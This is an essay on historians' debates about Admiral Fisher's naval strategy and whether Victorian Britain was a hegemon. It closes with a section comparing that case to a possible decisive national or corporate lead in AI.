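Jon Sumida argued in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989) that by 1904 Britain could no longer afford enough up-to-date ships of every type. It was paying for battleships to fight in Europe and for armoured cruisers, which were nearly as expensive, to protect trade. Fisher wanted one type of ship that could do both jobs.

The battlecruiser could catch any cruiser and outgun it. Its thin armour would be a serious weakness against a battleship unless it could hit from so far away that the enemy could not fire back accurately. This required better fire control, which meant working out where to aim when both ships were moving. A shell fired at 10,000 yards was in the air for about 15 seconds, and in that time a ship steaming at 20 knots moved about 170 yards, roughly its own length. The inventor Arthur Pollen was developing a machine to make the calculation.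 Sumida argues that Fisher preferred the battlecruiser to the *Dreadnought* from the start, and later thought that Pollen's system would let it defeat foreign dreadnoughts.

Angus Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, assembles some of the best evidence for this view. In January 1904 Fisher told Balfour that within a few years submarines would prevent any fleet from remaining in the Mediterranean or the English Channel. In May he wrote, "what is the use of Battleships as we have hitherto known them? NONE!" But he was attacking the existing kind of battleship. In the same paper he asked for a navy of four types of ship, including a 21-knot battleship. Selborne noted in the margin that the Japanese, then winning their war with Russia, did not seem to think the battleship was dead.

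### Nicholas Lambert on home waters

Nicholas Lambert added the submarine to this argument in a 1995 article and in *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999). In his account, Fisher thought the torpedo had made narrow seas too dangerous for battleships, and that fast foreign cruisers could easily destroy the small, old ships Britain kept on distant stations.

Fisher's answer, which Nicholas Lambert calls flotilla defence, was to fill home waters with submarines and destroyers, making the North Sea and the Channel too dangerous for any enemy to risk sending an army across. Battlecruiser squadrons would then be free to go wherever the empire or its trade needed them, on orders sent from London by cable and wireless. Britain would save money by using cheap torpedo craft at home and closing stations abroad. Sumida later contrasted Fisher with Mahan. As NOSI's *Geography, Technology, and British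 Naval Strategy in the Dreadnought Era* (2006) summarises it, Mahan wanted to concentrate at the centre, while Fisher thought Britain could defend its empire at the edges.

If Nicholas Lambert is right, Britain had the strongest navy but adopted for its own coast much of what the Jeune École had recommended to a weaker one. It would have settled for sea denial in the waters closest to home. Germany had torpedo craft too, so the North Sea would have been unsafe for British battleships as well as German ones. Britain could have stopped an invasion, but it could not have counted on landing an army on the German coast or protecting every merchant ship bound for Newcastle. The number of British battleships would also be a poor measure of British strength after 1904. Britain would still have controlled the oceans, because it lay across Germany's routes to the Atlantic.

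The war partly confirmed Fisher's 1904 prediction, whatever policy he drew from it. On 22 September 1914 one German submarine sank three old British armoured cruisers off the Dutch coast in little more than an hour, killing about 1,450 men. The next month the main British fleet retreated to the north of Ireland because its base at Scapa Flow, in the Orkney Islands, had no proper defences against submarines. But torpedoes had not closed every narrow sea, since British troops continued to cross the Channel.

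### What Britain ordered, 1904 to 1914

The ships Britain paid for are one test of these accounts. The Admiralty had settled the 1904–05 programme before Fisher took over. It included two battleships of the older kind, at about £1.5 million each, and three armoured cruisers. The table covers the next nine programmes. It leaves out ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for, and its prices are approximate.

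| Type | Fisher's programmes, 1905–06 to 1909–10 | Later programmes, 1910–11 to 1913–14 | Price of one under Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships | 14 | 17 | £1.7–1.9 million |
| Battlecruisers | 6 | 2 | £1.5–2.1 million |
| Destroyers | 49 | 76 | £95,000–140,000 |
| Coastal torpedo boats | 36 | 0 | £40,000 |
| Submarines | 46 | 34 | £50,000–90,000 |

At these prices, Fisher's 20 battleships and battlecruisers cost about £36 million and his 131 torpedo craft about £10 million, so nearly four fifths of the money went on large ships. This counts against Nicholas Lambert's argument, but less than it seems to, because flotilla defence was supposed to be cheap. All 46 submarines together cost about as much as one and a half battleships. Most of them, like the 36 torpedo boats, were small and suited to guarding the British coast. In August 1914 Britain had about 75 submarines and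 Germany fewer than 30. Fisher clearly took torpedo craft seriously, but he did not buy them instead of battleships.

Sumida's argument fits 1905–06 much better than the years that followed. Three of the four large ships of that year were battlecruisers, but only three of the next 16 were. Fisher's successors ordered even fewer. The first three battlecruisers joined the fleet in home waters instead of forming a squadron for the empire. A battlecruiser cost about as much as a battleship, so it could save money only by replacing both battleships and armoured cruisers. It replaced the armoured cruisers, but Britain continued to build battleships.

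Ross thinks Fisher defeated his own plan. Fisher had the *Dreadnought* built in little more than a year, partly to prove that its turbines and uniform heavy guns worked. The ship finished its trials in late 1906, but no battlecruiser was ready for testing until the autumn of 1908. The Admiralty therefore had to choose its next ships with a successful new battleship and an untried battlecruiser before it. Fisher had also asked a committee to study merging the two types, and in January 1906 it recommended that all the coming year's large ships be battleships like the *Dreadnought*.

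This is a plausible account of how Fisher could order a different fleet from the one he wanted. But accepting it means accepting much of Marder's view. According to Ross, the committee thought that Russia's defeat had weakened the case for fast cruisers in distant seas, and that the only likely threat now came from Germany, which was building battleships. Fisher had chosen the officers on the committee, so if he had a plan to replace the battleship, some of his closest supporters either did not know about it or did not agree with it.

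### Seligmann on war plans and missing papers

The flotilla argument is still "highly contentious", according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, and much of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. Under Fisher, the Admiralty drew up plans in 1907 and 1908 for fighting Germany with large armoured ships. Nicholas Lambert calls the 1907 plans a "smokescreen" and argues that the Admiralty produced them because Admiral Lord Charles Beresford, Fisher's chief enemy in the navy, had complained that it had no plan. Lambert believes the Admiralty did not put its real intentions on paper until March 1912.

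Seligmann, in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, objects that this reasoning is circular, because Nicholas Lambert rejects the 1907 plans partly because they lack details of flotilla defence, which is the theory in dispute. Other historians, though, had distrusted the plans long before Nicholas Lambert did. Peter Kemp, who edited them in 1964, thought them "unrealistic". But Captain George Ballard, who led the work and was one of the navy's most experienced planners, wrote in 1909 that the Admiralty had officially accepted them. Ballard had an obvious interest in defending his own work, though he was writing in an internal paper. Andrew Lambert also regards the plans as a serious attempt to think about a major war.

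The war orders of March 1909 are much harder to dismiss as propaganda, because the Admiralty kept them secret and sent typed copies only to the commanders of the fleets and home ports concerned. Modern destroyers would take turns watching the German coast, with cruisers behind them in case German light craft tried to drive them off. The "22 best battleships" would wait in the northern North Sea, and the 25 next best would be based between the Channel and the Wash, on the east coast of England. When the destroyers reported that the German fleet was out, the battleships would try to bring it to battle. The orders therefore assigned the flotilla to scout for the battle fleet, not to replace it.

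Only about two per cent of the files that the Admiralty registered still exist. It pulped its own copy of the 1909 orders in 1959, but Fisher's assistant, Commander Thomas Crease, had kept another. The Admiralty's indexes list the titles and subjects of files that it later destroyed, including this one. Seligmann therefore argues that anyone who blames missing papers for a lack of evidence should be able to name the papers. This demand is reasonable, but it suits official business better than Fisher's private intentions, because clerks would not have indexed a policy that he discussed only in conversation.

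The revisionists can fairly reply that the surviving papers are a poor sample. Buckey notes that Admiral Sir Henry Oliver destroyed his diaries because he had been rude about other people in them, and that Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson, who succeeded Fisher, left no papers. Sumida maintains that even a careful reading of everything Fisher printed would reveal "only fragments" of his thinking. That is a good reason to distrust a printed memorandum, but it is not evidence of what Fisher thought instead.

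Sumida has also relied on missing evidence in a dispute about gunnery. He believes that by 1912 the navy had secretly given up long-range fighting and planned instead to close to medium range, fire rapidly for a few minutes and turn away before German torpedoes arrived. He calls his case "very strong" but "necessarily circumstantial". Seligmann answers with the fleet's orders. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe told his ships before May 1912 to open fire at 15,000 yards, and in August 1914 he gave the same range for his most heavily armed ships. Seligmann also cites instructions of March 1914 in which Admiral Sir George Callaghan wanted ships to open fire at 15,000 yards but expected to gain the upper hand at 8,000 to 10,000. Callaghan's instructions partly fit Sumida's view of the range, but none of these orders describes the sudden attack and withdrawal that Sumida proposes.

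### Morgan-Owen on invasion

David Morgan-Owen questions whether flotilla defence was new. In *History is a Record of Exploded Ideas* (2013), he argues that small craft had long been the foundation of Britain's naval defence against invasion, and that the revisionists were wrong to think Fisher had broken with a tradition of relying on armoured ships. He finds that in 1909 Fisher was still committed to blockading the enemy's fleet and considered this essential to protecting Britain.

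Fear of invasion also gave the Admiralty a reason to keep its battleships at home. *The Recall of the Legions* (Morgan-Owen 2014) describes a secret committee that met in November 1907 to decide where the fleet should be if Germany tried to land an army. The committee concluded that if the fleet was in the south and had not mobilised, the Germans had "a very fair chance" of landing 80,000 men anywhere between Yarmouth and Newcastle, even if the Admiralty heard within about 12 hours that the transports had sailed. The Germans had an equal chance anywhere from Hull southwards if the Home Fleet had mobilised but was at Cromarty, in the north of Scotland.

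This is strong evidence that the Admiralty did not yet trust its flotilla to stop an invasion. If submarines and destroyers could have stopped one alone, it would have mattered much less whether the battleships were at Cromarty or in the Channel. Nicholas Lambert could answer that the flotilla was still growing in 1907 and that Fisher was planning for a later date, but the 1909 orders still relied on battleships.

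The danger from Germany differed from the old danger from France. France was much closer, but Germany had more merchant ships to carry troops and kept its fleet in or near the North Sea. British plans to help France added to the problem. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of Morgan-Owen's later book, explains that sending the army to the continent would leave Britain short of soldiers, so the main fleet would have to stay near the coast to make up for the shortage.

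Historians also disagree about the new Home Fleet of 1907. Nicholas Lambert believes that Fisher built it around the torpedo. But in December 1906 Fisher wrote that by April 1908 its newest ships, based at the Nore in the Thames estuary or at Dover, would be enough "to cope at once with the whole German Fleet". He could hardly have meant submarines alone. Buckey finds that the first reason for the fleet was the Liberal government's demand for savings, and that the Admiralty added the German threat during the autumn of 1906. He supports Sumida on money but rejects Nicholas Lambert's account of the fleet.

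### Churchill and the submarines of 1914

Nicholas Lambert argues that Fisher's idea survived his retirement through Winston Churchill, who became First Lord in 1911. In December 1913 he asked the Cabinet for nearly £53 million. Opponents wanted to cut two of the four battleships planned for 1914–15. Churchill replied that even four would barely maintain the agreed lead of 60 per cent over Germany. The following month Lloyd George, the Chancellor, offered to accept all four in return for large savings the year after.

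According to Nicholas Lambert, by July 1914 Churchill had persuaded the Sea Lords to replace some of these battleships with submarines, and only the outbreak of war prevented the change. In a draft of his memoirs, Churchill did describe a plan to replace two of the battleships with smaller vessels. A battleship then cost about £2.5 million and a submarine about £100,000, so two battleships would have paid for 50 submarines, more than Fisher had ordered in five years.

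Christopher Bell disputes what such a plan would have meant. As the International Churchill Society (2014) summarises his argument, Churchill wanted submarines to protect British interests in the Mediterranean, but still believed that Britain needed more battleships and battlecruisers than Germany. He did not want to rely on flotilla defence in the North Sea or to send the large ships to distant waters. Nicholas Lambert replied to Bell in 2012, and Bell answered him the next year (Capet, 2015). Buckey agrees with Bell that Lambert overstated how far the Admiralty had committed itself.

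Bell distinguishes between the Mediterranean and the North Sea. Britain could have used submarines in place of battleships in the Mediterranean because it wanted its battleships in the North Sea, so proof that Churchill meant to drop two battleships would not prove that he had accepted Fisher's supposed strategy. Callaghan's orders for the North Sea suggest that the battle fleet and the flotilla were becoming more closely linked. In March 1914 he told his destroyers both to attack enemy battleships with torpedoes and to protect British battleships from enemy torpedo craft.

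### Agreement, disagreement and the evidence still needed

Both sides accept that money mattered. Seligmann has called Nicholas Lambert's financial explanation for the redistribution of the fleet compelling, though he thinks the German threat was also a reason. Both sides also agree that submarines and battlecruisers never replaced the battle fleet, and that the torpedo changed how Britain planned to use that fleet. In the last years before the war, the Admiralty gave up its plans for a close blockade of Germany in favour of a distant one.

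Historians still disagree about what Fisher intended. The revisionists accuse their critics of simply going back to Marder. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen deny this in *Evolution or Revolution?*. They see gradual change that began before Fisher, whereas Marder, like the revisionists, believed that Fisher had carried out a revolution. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen would rather explain what the Admiralty did than what Fisher may have hoped to do. They add that Sumida and Nicholas Lambert disagree about what the revolution was, and that both have recently changed their positions.

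On the question of British mastery, the critics have the better case. Fisher may well have doubted in 1904 that battleships could survive in narrow seas, but the navy he led kept buying them, stationing them in the North Sea and planning to fight with them there. Its leaders had not given up command of those waters, although they expected to have to fight for it.

The most useful documents for 1914 would be the Admiralty's July papers on the building programme, if they specified which ships were to replace the battleships and in which sea they were to serve. The 1909 orders settle what Fisher's own policy was only at the end of his time in office. Orders from 1905 or 1906 for the battle fleet to leave the North Sea to the flotilla when war began would vindicate Nicholas Lambert, but nobody has yet produced any.

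## Whether Britain was a hegemon

The Admiralty planned to fight Germany in the North Sea in order to defend Britain. Hegemony goes much further, because it means the power to set rules for other states. Lacher and Germann explain in *Before Hegemony* that scholars of international relations took up the idea in the 1970s because they thought American power was declining and feared for the open world economy. Victorian Britain was these scholars' main earlier example, so their theory depends heavily on whether Britain fits it.

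### One state to keep the world economy open

The theory of hegemonic stability holds that an open world economy needs one dominant state to supply public goods. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep others from using. A sea without pirates is close to a public good, because a Danish ship that crosses it does not make it less safe for a Dutch one, and the navy that removed the pirates cannot easily deny that safety to countries that did not help pay for it.

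Every state is therefore tempted to leave the cost to someone else. A state will gain by paying for the good alone only if

its share of the benefit × the total benefit > the total cost.

Suppose that clearing out pirates would save the world's merchants £10 million a year and cost £2 million. A country with a tenth of the trade would gain only £1 million and so lose money by doing the work alone, but one with a quarter of the trade would gain £2.5 million and could sensibly pay the whole cost.

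Charles Kindleberger, an American economic historian, applied this reasoning to the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he argued that a stable world economy needs a country that keeps its market open to goods others cannot sell elsewhere, lends abroad steadily, and lends freely in a financial crisis. As O'Brien and Pigman summarise his conclusion in *Free trade, British hegemony and the international economic order* (1992), Britain had done this before 1914 but could not afford to afterwards, while the United States had the money but neither the knowledge nor the political will.

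Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, gave more weight to self-interest. He argued that a dominant state wants open trade because it earns income and because other countries come to depend on that trade more than it does. He tested the idea on six periods since 1820, and only three fitted well. For example, trade became more open between 1900 and 1913, although Britain's lead was shrinking. Krasner concluded that the theory had to allow for domestic politics, which can keep a country on an old policy after its position has changed.

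Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, thought that the most efficient economy gains most from open markets and needs military and political power to keep them open. According to Lacher and Germann, he thought Britain was a hegemon mainly on distant seas and only kept its competitors in balance in Europe. His version is therefore less vulnerable to evidence about Europe, but it is also a weaker claim, since Europe had most of the great powers and much of the world's industry.

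George Modelski made naval power central to his theory of long cycles. In this theory, a great war about once a century leaves one state as world leader, with at least half of the major powers' naval strength. Its leadership then declines until the next great war. Modelski named Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain twice and the United States as leaders. Long-cycle theorists also look for a lead in the most advanced industries, as Oh notes. Modelski dated the strongest phase of Britain's second period of leadership from 1815 to about 1850. His theory therefore does not require Britain to have been supreme until 1914, and the fall in its naval share to two fifths in 1862, which he calculated with Thompson, is not a serious problem for it. But a share of the world's warships cannot show whether other governments followed Britain's lead.

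### Threats and bargains over tariffs

If Britain created an open trading system, its diplomats should have left a record of threats and offers. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and 19th Century Tariff Levels in Europe*, finds that Britain generally did not behave as hegemonic stability theory requires. He found only one clear case of Britain tying tariffs to security in the main study of British commercial policy he used. In 1836 Britain warned Portugal that higher duties might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised them anyway. Few European states depended more on British protection, so the same threat was unlikely to work on France or Prussia.

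Britain then opened its own market without asking for anything in return. It repealed the Corn Laws, which protected its grain farmers, in 1846, and the Navigation Acts, which reserved much of its trade for British ships, in 1849. O'Brien (2003), in *The Governance of Globalization*, thinks ministers were dealing with political and financial problems at home and did not imagine they were providing a public good for the world. Few European countries followed at first, and Britain had given up much of its bargaining power.

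Stein (1984), in *The hegemon's dilemma*, argues that tariffs came down through bargains that the leading state could get only by accepting unequal terms. The Anglo-French treaty of 1860 is the clearest example. Britain abolished its duties on French manufactures, cut those on wine and brandy, and gave every other country the same terms. France ended its bans on British goods but could still charge duties of up to 30 per cent, and it gave its lower rates only to countries that signed treaties with it. Those treaties contained most-favoured-nation clauses, which gave each partner any concession the other later made to a third country. Lower duties spread across much of Europe in this way, mainly through the treaties France negotiated.

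Stein's point weakens the idea that free trade was a public good. A government can easily put a higher duty on one country's goods, but it cannot easily keep that country's ships out of a safe sea in peacetime. The treaties covered only part of the world, and Russia and the United States stayed outside them.

McKeown explains changes in tariffs by a "political business cycle", in which governments face more demands for protection in bad years than in good ones. Stein objects that this may explain why tariffs rise while a hegemon is strong, but not why the hegemon itself wants to lower them in good times. He also doubts that the system collapsed as Britain declined. Much of the new protection of the 1880s was against grain from the United States, which had never joined the system, and Stein thinks only a complete break in relations, such as a war, could have destroyed it.

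Britain could force open much weaker countries such as China, but it could not even make its self-governing colonies adopt free trade. O'Brien and Pigman cite average tariffs on manufactures in 1902 of 131 per cent in Russia, 71 per cent in the United States, 32 per cent in France, 25 per cent in Germany and 17 per cent in Canada. Lawson (1983), in *Hegemony and the Structure of International Trade Reassessed*, found that trade at three important ports on the Arabian coast generally became more restricted as Britain became predominant. Three ports are a small sample, but the theory ought to work best where Britain had so few rivals.

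### British and French tariffs compared

Britain may still have led by example, but only if its own trade was freer than other countries'. The economic historian John Nye disputed that it was in a 1991 article that Dormois and Lains reprint in *Classical Trade Protectionism 1815–1914*. He divided each year's customs revenue by the value of imports. The table gives some of his averages.

| Years | Britain (%) | France (%) |
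|---|---|---|
| 1821–25 | 53.1 | 20.3 |
| 1841–45 | 32.2 | 17.9 |
| 1856–60 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 1866–70 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 1876–80 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 1891–95 | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| 1911–13 | 5.4 | 8.8 |

By this measure, France was more open than Britain until the late 1870s. Nye still held that view almost twenty years later in *Political Economy of Anglo-French Trade, 1689-1899* (2009).

Averages based on tariff revenue miss bans, which bring in no revenue, and France banned most cotton textiles until 1860. Nye tried to correct for this by treating banned textiles as if they had paid a 50 per cent duty, and by applying the old duties to the mix of goods that France imported in later, freer decades. These corrections raised the French average for 1837–46 only from about 17 per cent to 19 per cent at most, still far below the British figure.

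Douglas Irwin, an economist who replied to Nye in 1993, thinks customs revenue is the wrong measure of protection. A protective duty makes foreign goods more expensive than competing goods made at home, and most of the duties Britain kept after 1860 did not do this. In 1881 Britain imported tobacco worth about £1.4 million and charged £8.4 million in duty on it, more than two fifths of all its customs revenue. There was no home crop to protect, though Nye points out that the duties gave British cigar makers some advantage. Britain taxed foreign brandy at 10s. 5d. a gallon and British spirits at 10s., and the extra fivepence was to make up for what the tax rules cost British distillers. In 1877 France charged between 27 and 50 per cent on pig and bar iron, while Britain charged nothing.

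Wine is the hardest case. Before the 1860 treaty with France, Britain taxed wine by the gallon, which fell much more heavily on cheap French wine than on expensive wine from Portugal, where British merchants had interests. French sales to Britain rose fivefold in the decade after the treaty. Nye adds that high wine prices helped British brewers. Irwin answers that by the 1880s the tax on beer was 9 to 26 per cent of its price and the duty on French wine was 10 to 16 per cent, so the brewers no longer had much of an advantage.

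Irwin is convincing about the years after 1860, but he accepts that Britain was quite protectionist before the 1840s. That earlier period does not fit the theory of hegemonic stability well. French duties were already falling while British ones were higher, so France was not simply following a British example.

### Power over Europe

The economic historian Patrick O'Brien first argued against the idea of British hegemony together with Geoffrey Pigman, and later developed the argument alone. O'Brien argues that Britain had "primacy", meaning it was the first among several powers. A hegemon in his sense combines force with other states' consent to its leadership, and he thinks only the United States has been one since Rome.

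He compares what the two countries did after their greatest victories. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, no European state asked Britain to lead, and Castlereagh, the British Foreign Secretary, did not try to settle rules for trade. The other powers supported rebuilding France partly to check Britain. In 1944, by contrast, the United States led the negotiations at Bretton Woods that set rules for exchange rates and international lending. It then gave western Europe aid and military protection, and it could threaten to shut other countries' exports out of its own market, the richest in the world. Victorian governments would not make that threat. When protectionism revived in the 1870s, Britain did not call a congress to resist it and trusted that other countries would see the sense of free trade.

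The United States could also run deficits for decades because foreigners were willing to hold dollars. Foreigners held sterling too, but British governments nearly always balanced their budgets and did not use the pound to pay for power abroad. Lacher and Germann cite John Hobson's finding that between 1820 and 1913 Britain spent a smaller share of national income on its armed forces than any other great power. Andrew Lambert treats this low spending as a sign that Britain got what it wanted cheaply, whereas O'Brien treats it as a sign that Britain could attempt little.

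O'Brien's standard is very high. The United States rose to its position during a war that ruined or exhausted its competitors, and if a hegemon has to match that, the term fits only one country in one period. Lacher and Germann accept this and conclude that hegemony is not useful as a general pattern in history. A defender of Kindleberger could reply that a state may provide public goods without planning to, so British ministers' modest intentions do not settle whether Britain was a hegemon.

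John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, defines a hegemon more strictly, in military terms, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), as a state so strong that no other state in its system could put up a serious fight against it. He thinks oceans make it almost impossible to dominate the whole world, so a state can at best dominate its own region, as the United States does in the Americas. Britain did not come close to this, since Austria, France, Prussia and Russia were also great powers, and Britain was afraid of France for much of the century.

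British ministers knew these limits. John Darwin, in *Victorian Origins* (2010), quotes the Prime Minister, Lord Grey, telling Palmerston in April 1833 that Britain was too busy with Belgium and Portugal to take on the crisis in the Ottoman Empire as well. "We had no available force", Grey wrote. In 1858 Palmerston told the Commons that France, Russia and the United States depended so little on naval warfare that even a defeat at sea would not materially affect them. Darwin thinks people talk "much nonsense" about Victorian hegemony.

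Britain was not a hegemon by Mearsheimer's definition, because it did not dominate Europe. That does not refute Gilpin, who never claimed that Britain dominated Europe, or Kindleberger, whose argument was about markets and loans.

### Piracy, charts, cables, sterling and open ports

Defenders of British leadership point to services that other countries used. In a passage quoted in War on the Rocks, Matzke insists that British influence came from naval power as well as from industry, finance and commerce.

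The suppression of piracy is the clearest naval example. In August 1816 a British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers, whose corsairs had long seized European ships and enslaved their crews, and the ruler freed more than a thousand captives. British warships later hunted pirates in the Aegean, the Caribbean and the seas off Borneo and China. But American warships also patrolled the Caribbean, and Algiers remained a danger to shipping until a French army captured it in 1830. British claims about pirates need some caution because from 1825 Parliament paid crews £20 for each pirate they killed or captured. Critics suspected that some of the dead off Borneo were only local enemies of a British adventurer. Parliament abolished the fixed payment in 1850.

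Britain also provided charts, a less violent service. The Admiralty began selling them to the public in the 1820s and had nearly 2,000 in its catalogue by 1855. It could have kept them secret, but it let foreign captains buy them too, so French and British ships alike could use them to avoid reefs.

Submarine cables were much less like a public good. British companies owned about two thirds of the world's cables in the early 1890s and charged for every message. During the Boer War the British government censored telegrams on the lines to southern Africa, which gave France and Germany a good reason to lay their own cables.

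Sterling was more widely useful. Merchants in many countries paid one another with bills drawn on London, and the Bank of England kept the pound convertible into gold at a fixed price for almost a century. But O'Brien finds that the Bank took no responsibility for the world's monetary system and hardly acted as a lender of last resort even for banks in the empire. In November 1890 Barings, a leading London bank, nearly failed after lending too much to Argentina. To protect its reserves, the Bank of England borrowed £3 million in gold from the Bank of France and obtained another £1.5 million from Russia, though a year earlier Parliament had paid for a fleet meant to beat those two countries. Britain therefore does poorly on Kindleberger's test of lending in a crisis.

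Britain does much better on his test of an open market. When cheap American and Russian grain reached Europe from the 1870s, many continental governments raised tariffs, but Britain let the grain in even though its own farmers suffered. It also ran Gibraltar, Singapore and Hong Kong as free ports, where foreign merchants could trade alongside British ones. Foreigners gained from this even when their own governments gave Britain nothing in return.

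### What the navy did and what trade and finance did

Naval strength explains the attacks on pirates, the surveys behind the charts and the opening of Chinese ports by force. It also protected the colonies and bases from which British merchants traded. But it had little effect on tariffs among the stronger states. If fear of the navy had lowered them, countries with exposed coasts and weak fleets should have had the lowest duties. Yet in 1902 Spain had tariffs of 76 per cent on manufactures, four years after losing two squadrons to the United States. Norway, which was no more exposed than Spain, had tariffs of 12 per cent.

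France signed the treaty of 1860 while it was building ironclads to put pressure on Britain, so it was hardly giving in to British sea power. It wanted British friendship for political reasons, and it had a large British market to sell to. The gold standard also spread without naval pressure. Germany adopted it after unification, other countries followed, and neither the Bank of England nor the Foreign Office had a programme to promote it.

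The navy may have helped sterling indirectly. O'Brien attributes the stability of money before 1914 partly to the absence of serious war. If Matzke and Andrew Lambert are right that British ships helped to deter such a war, the navy also deserves some credit for that stability, but only to the extent that it helped keep the peace.

Naval power and trade are harder to separate before 1815. Whiteneck (1998), in *Creating British Global Leadership*, traces the Pax Britannica to a trading community that Britain built between 1750 and 1792, before its greatest naval victories. But O'Brien (2017), in *Was the First Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture*, lists foreign trade among the causes of British industrialisation and says that heavy state spending on the navy promoted and sustained that trade. He also thinks Britain's competitive lead over all other economies lasted only from 1846 to 1873.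 For most of the century after Waterloo, then, the navy protected a commercial position that earlier wars had helped to win, while other countries were catching up.

Britain's navy could deny an enemy the use of the sea, which its trade and finance could not do. In peacetime, German merchant ships used the sea as freely as British ones, but only as long as Britain allowed it. Within hours of declaring war in August 1914, Britain began cutting Germany's submarine cables, and its navy soon drove German merchant ships off the oceans.

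## What the British case can show about a single leader in AI

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether one country or company could get so far ahead that nobody else could resist it. Very few of them refer to the Royal Navy. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), a paper on European law, warns that one state's dominance in AI could upset the balance of power and mentions British naval dominance in its notes. Other writers draw comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, the wars against Napoleon and Hitler, or the atomic bomb.

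### The precedents that AI writers use

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) begins with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and describes how the Trump administration is preparing for American dominance in AI. The Industrial Revolution is a better precedent for a lead shared by several countries than for dominance by one. Britain industrialised first, but by O'Brien's dates its competitive lead lasted less than thirty years.

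The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI competition between the United States and China with the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s. He wants the two countries to negotiate limits on AI, as Washington and Moscow eventually did on nuclear weapons.

A 2026 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, offers something closer to a general theory. It defines an AI hegemon as a company or government that no rival or coalition can effectively constrain. A leader gets there if

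time it needs to make its power self-sustaining < time rivals need to notice the threat, agree and act.

Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all expanded quickly at first. When they slowed down, their enemies had time to combine, even enemies as hostile to each other as the United States and the Soviet Union. The essay forecasts that a fast enough transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would make the United States a hegemon, while a transition lasting decades would give China and smaller powers time to work together.

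All three of those powers were conquering their neighbours. Levy and Thompson found that coalitions often formed against such states but seldom against the leading sea power. The British case therefore suggests that a leader may not need to stay ahead of a coalition if its rivals don't feel that it threatens their territory or their governments. Rivals would probably view a country that merely sold the best AI much as they viewed Victorian Britain, but if it could disable their weapons, they would see it as more like Napoleon's France.

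Critics of a bid for American dominance in AI expect it to provoke resistance, especially from China, and doubt that dominance would achieve as much as its supporters hope. After the Soviet collapse, the United States was further ahead of its military rivals than Britain had ever been, yet it could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

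Britain's telegraph cables may be a better parallel than its battleships. A worldwide network was expensive to build and became more useful as it reached more places. Britain also controlled many of the landing sites and much of the capacity to lay and repair cables. It could read or delay other countries' messages, and in 1914 it could cut Germany off. Countries that rely on foreign chips, data centres and AI models may become dependent in the same way. But Britain's advantage weakened as rivals laid their own cables and began to use radio.

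The owner of a network may also help its competitors. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread, much as British cables carried French and German telegrams in peacetime.

### The case that an AI lead could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of the strong view in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and thought a lead of a few months might be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the rest of the reasoning, which is that AI would produce new weapons and other technologies, and beyond some point the leader could keep or increase its advantage indefinitely.

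Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this might happen without anyone planning it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. The first project to build it would have to decide whom it should obey, and the obvious choice would be the project's own board. If the AGI then quickly designed much better AI, the project could have superintelligence before anyone else caught up. The project might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop them from developing superintelligence. It could choose to share its power, but until it did, it would in effect be a world government.

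A leading AI project might become a world government, though Forethought, a research organisation, calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much of the work the project can do without outsiders. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until the leader gave them access to its AI. A private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first.

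Simple arithmetic shows why speed matters so much. Suppose that a single number measured what an AI could do, that it doubled every *d* months on both sides, and that the follower stayed *L* months behind. Then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(*L*/*d*).

On a hypothetical single measure of AI capability, a leader nine months ahead would be twice as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubled every nine months, eight times as capable if it doubled every three months, and 512 times as capable if it doubled every month. No such measure exists, and shortages of chips or electricity could slow the doubling. Even so, a few months could matter far more in AI than they did at sea, because an AI system could help design its successor. The *Gloire* gave France an early lead in ironclads but could not help design the next ship.

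AI already helps to build its successors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. Models cannot yet build their successors without people, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, judges that they may be close to doing so.

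A comment on the LessWrong essay gives another reason to expect a more decisive lead. Copies of one AI could probably cooperate much better than different people or rival AIs can, so an organisation made of them might not become clumsy as it grew, an advantage the Victorian Admiralty did not have.

Nuclear weapons make it very hard for a leader in AI to gain a decisive military advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence could provide one only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The paper adds that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

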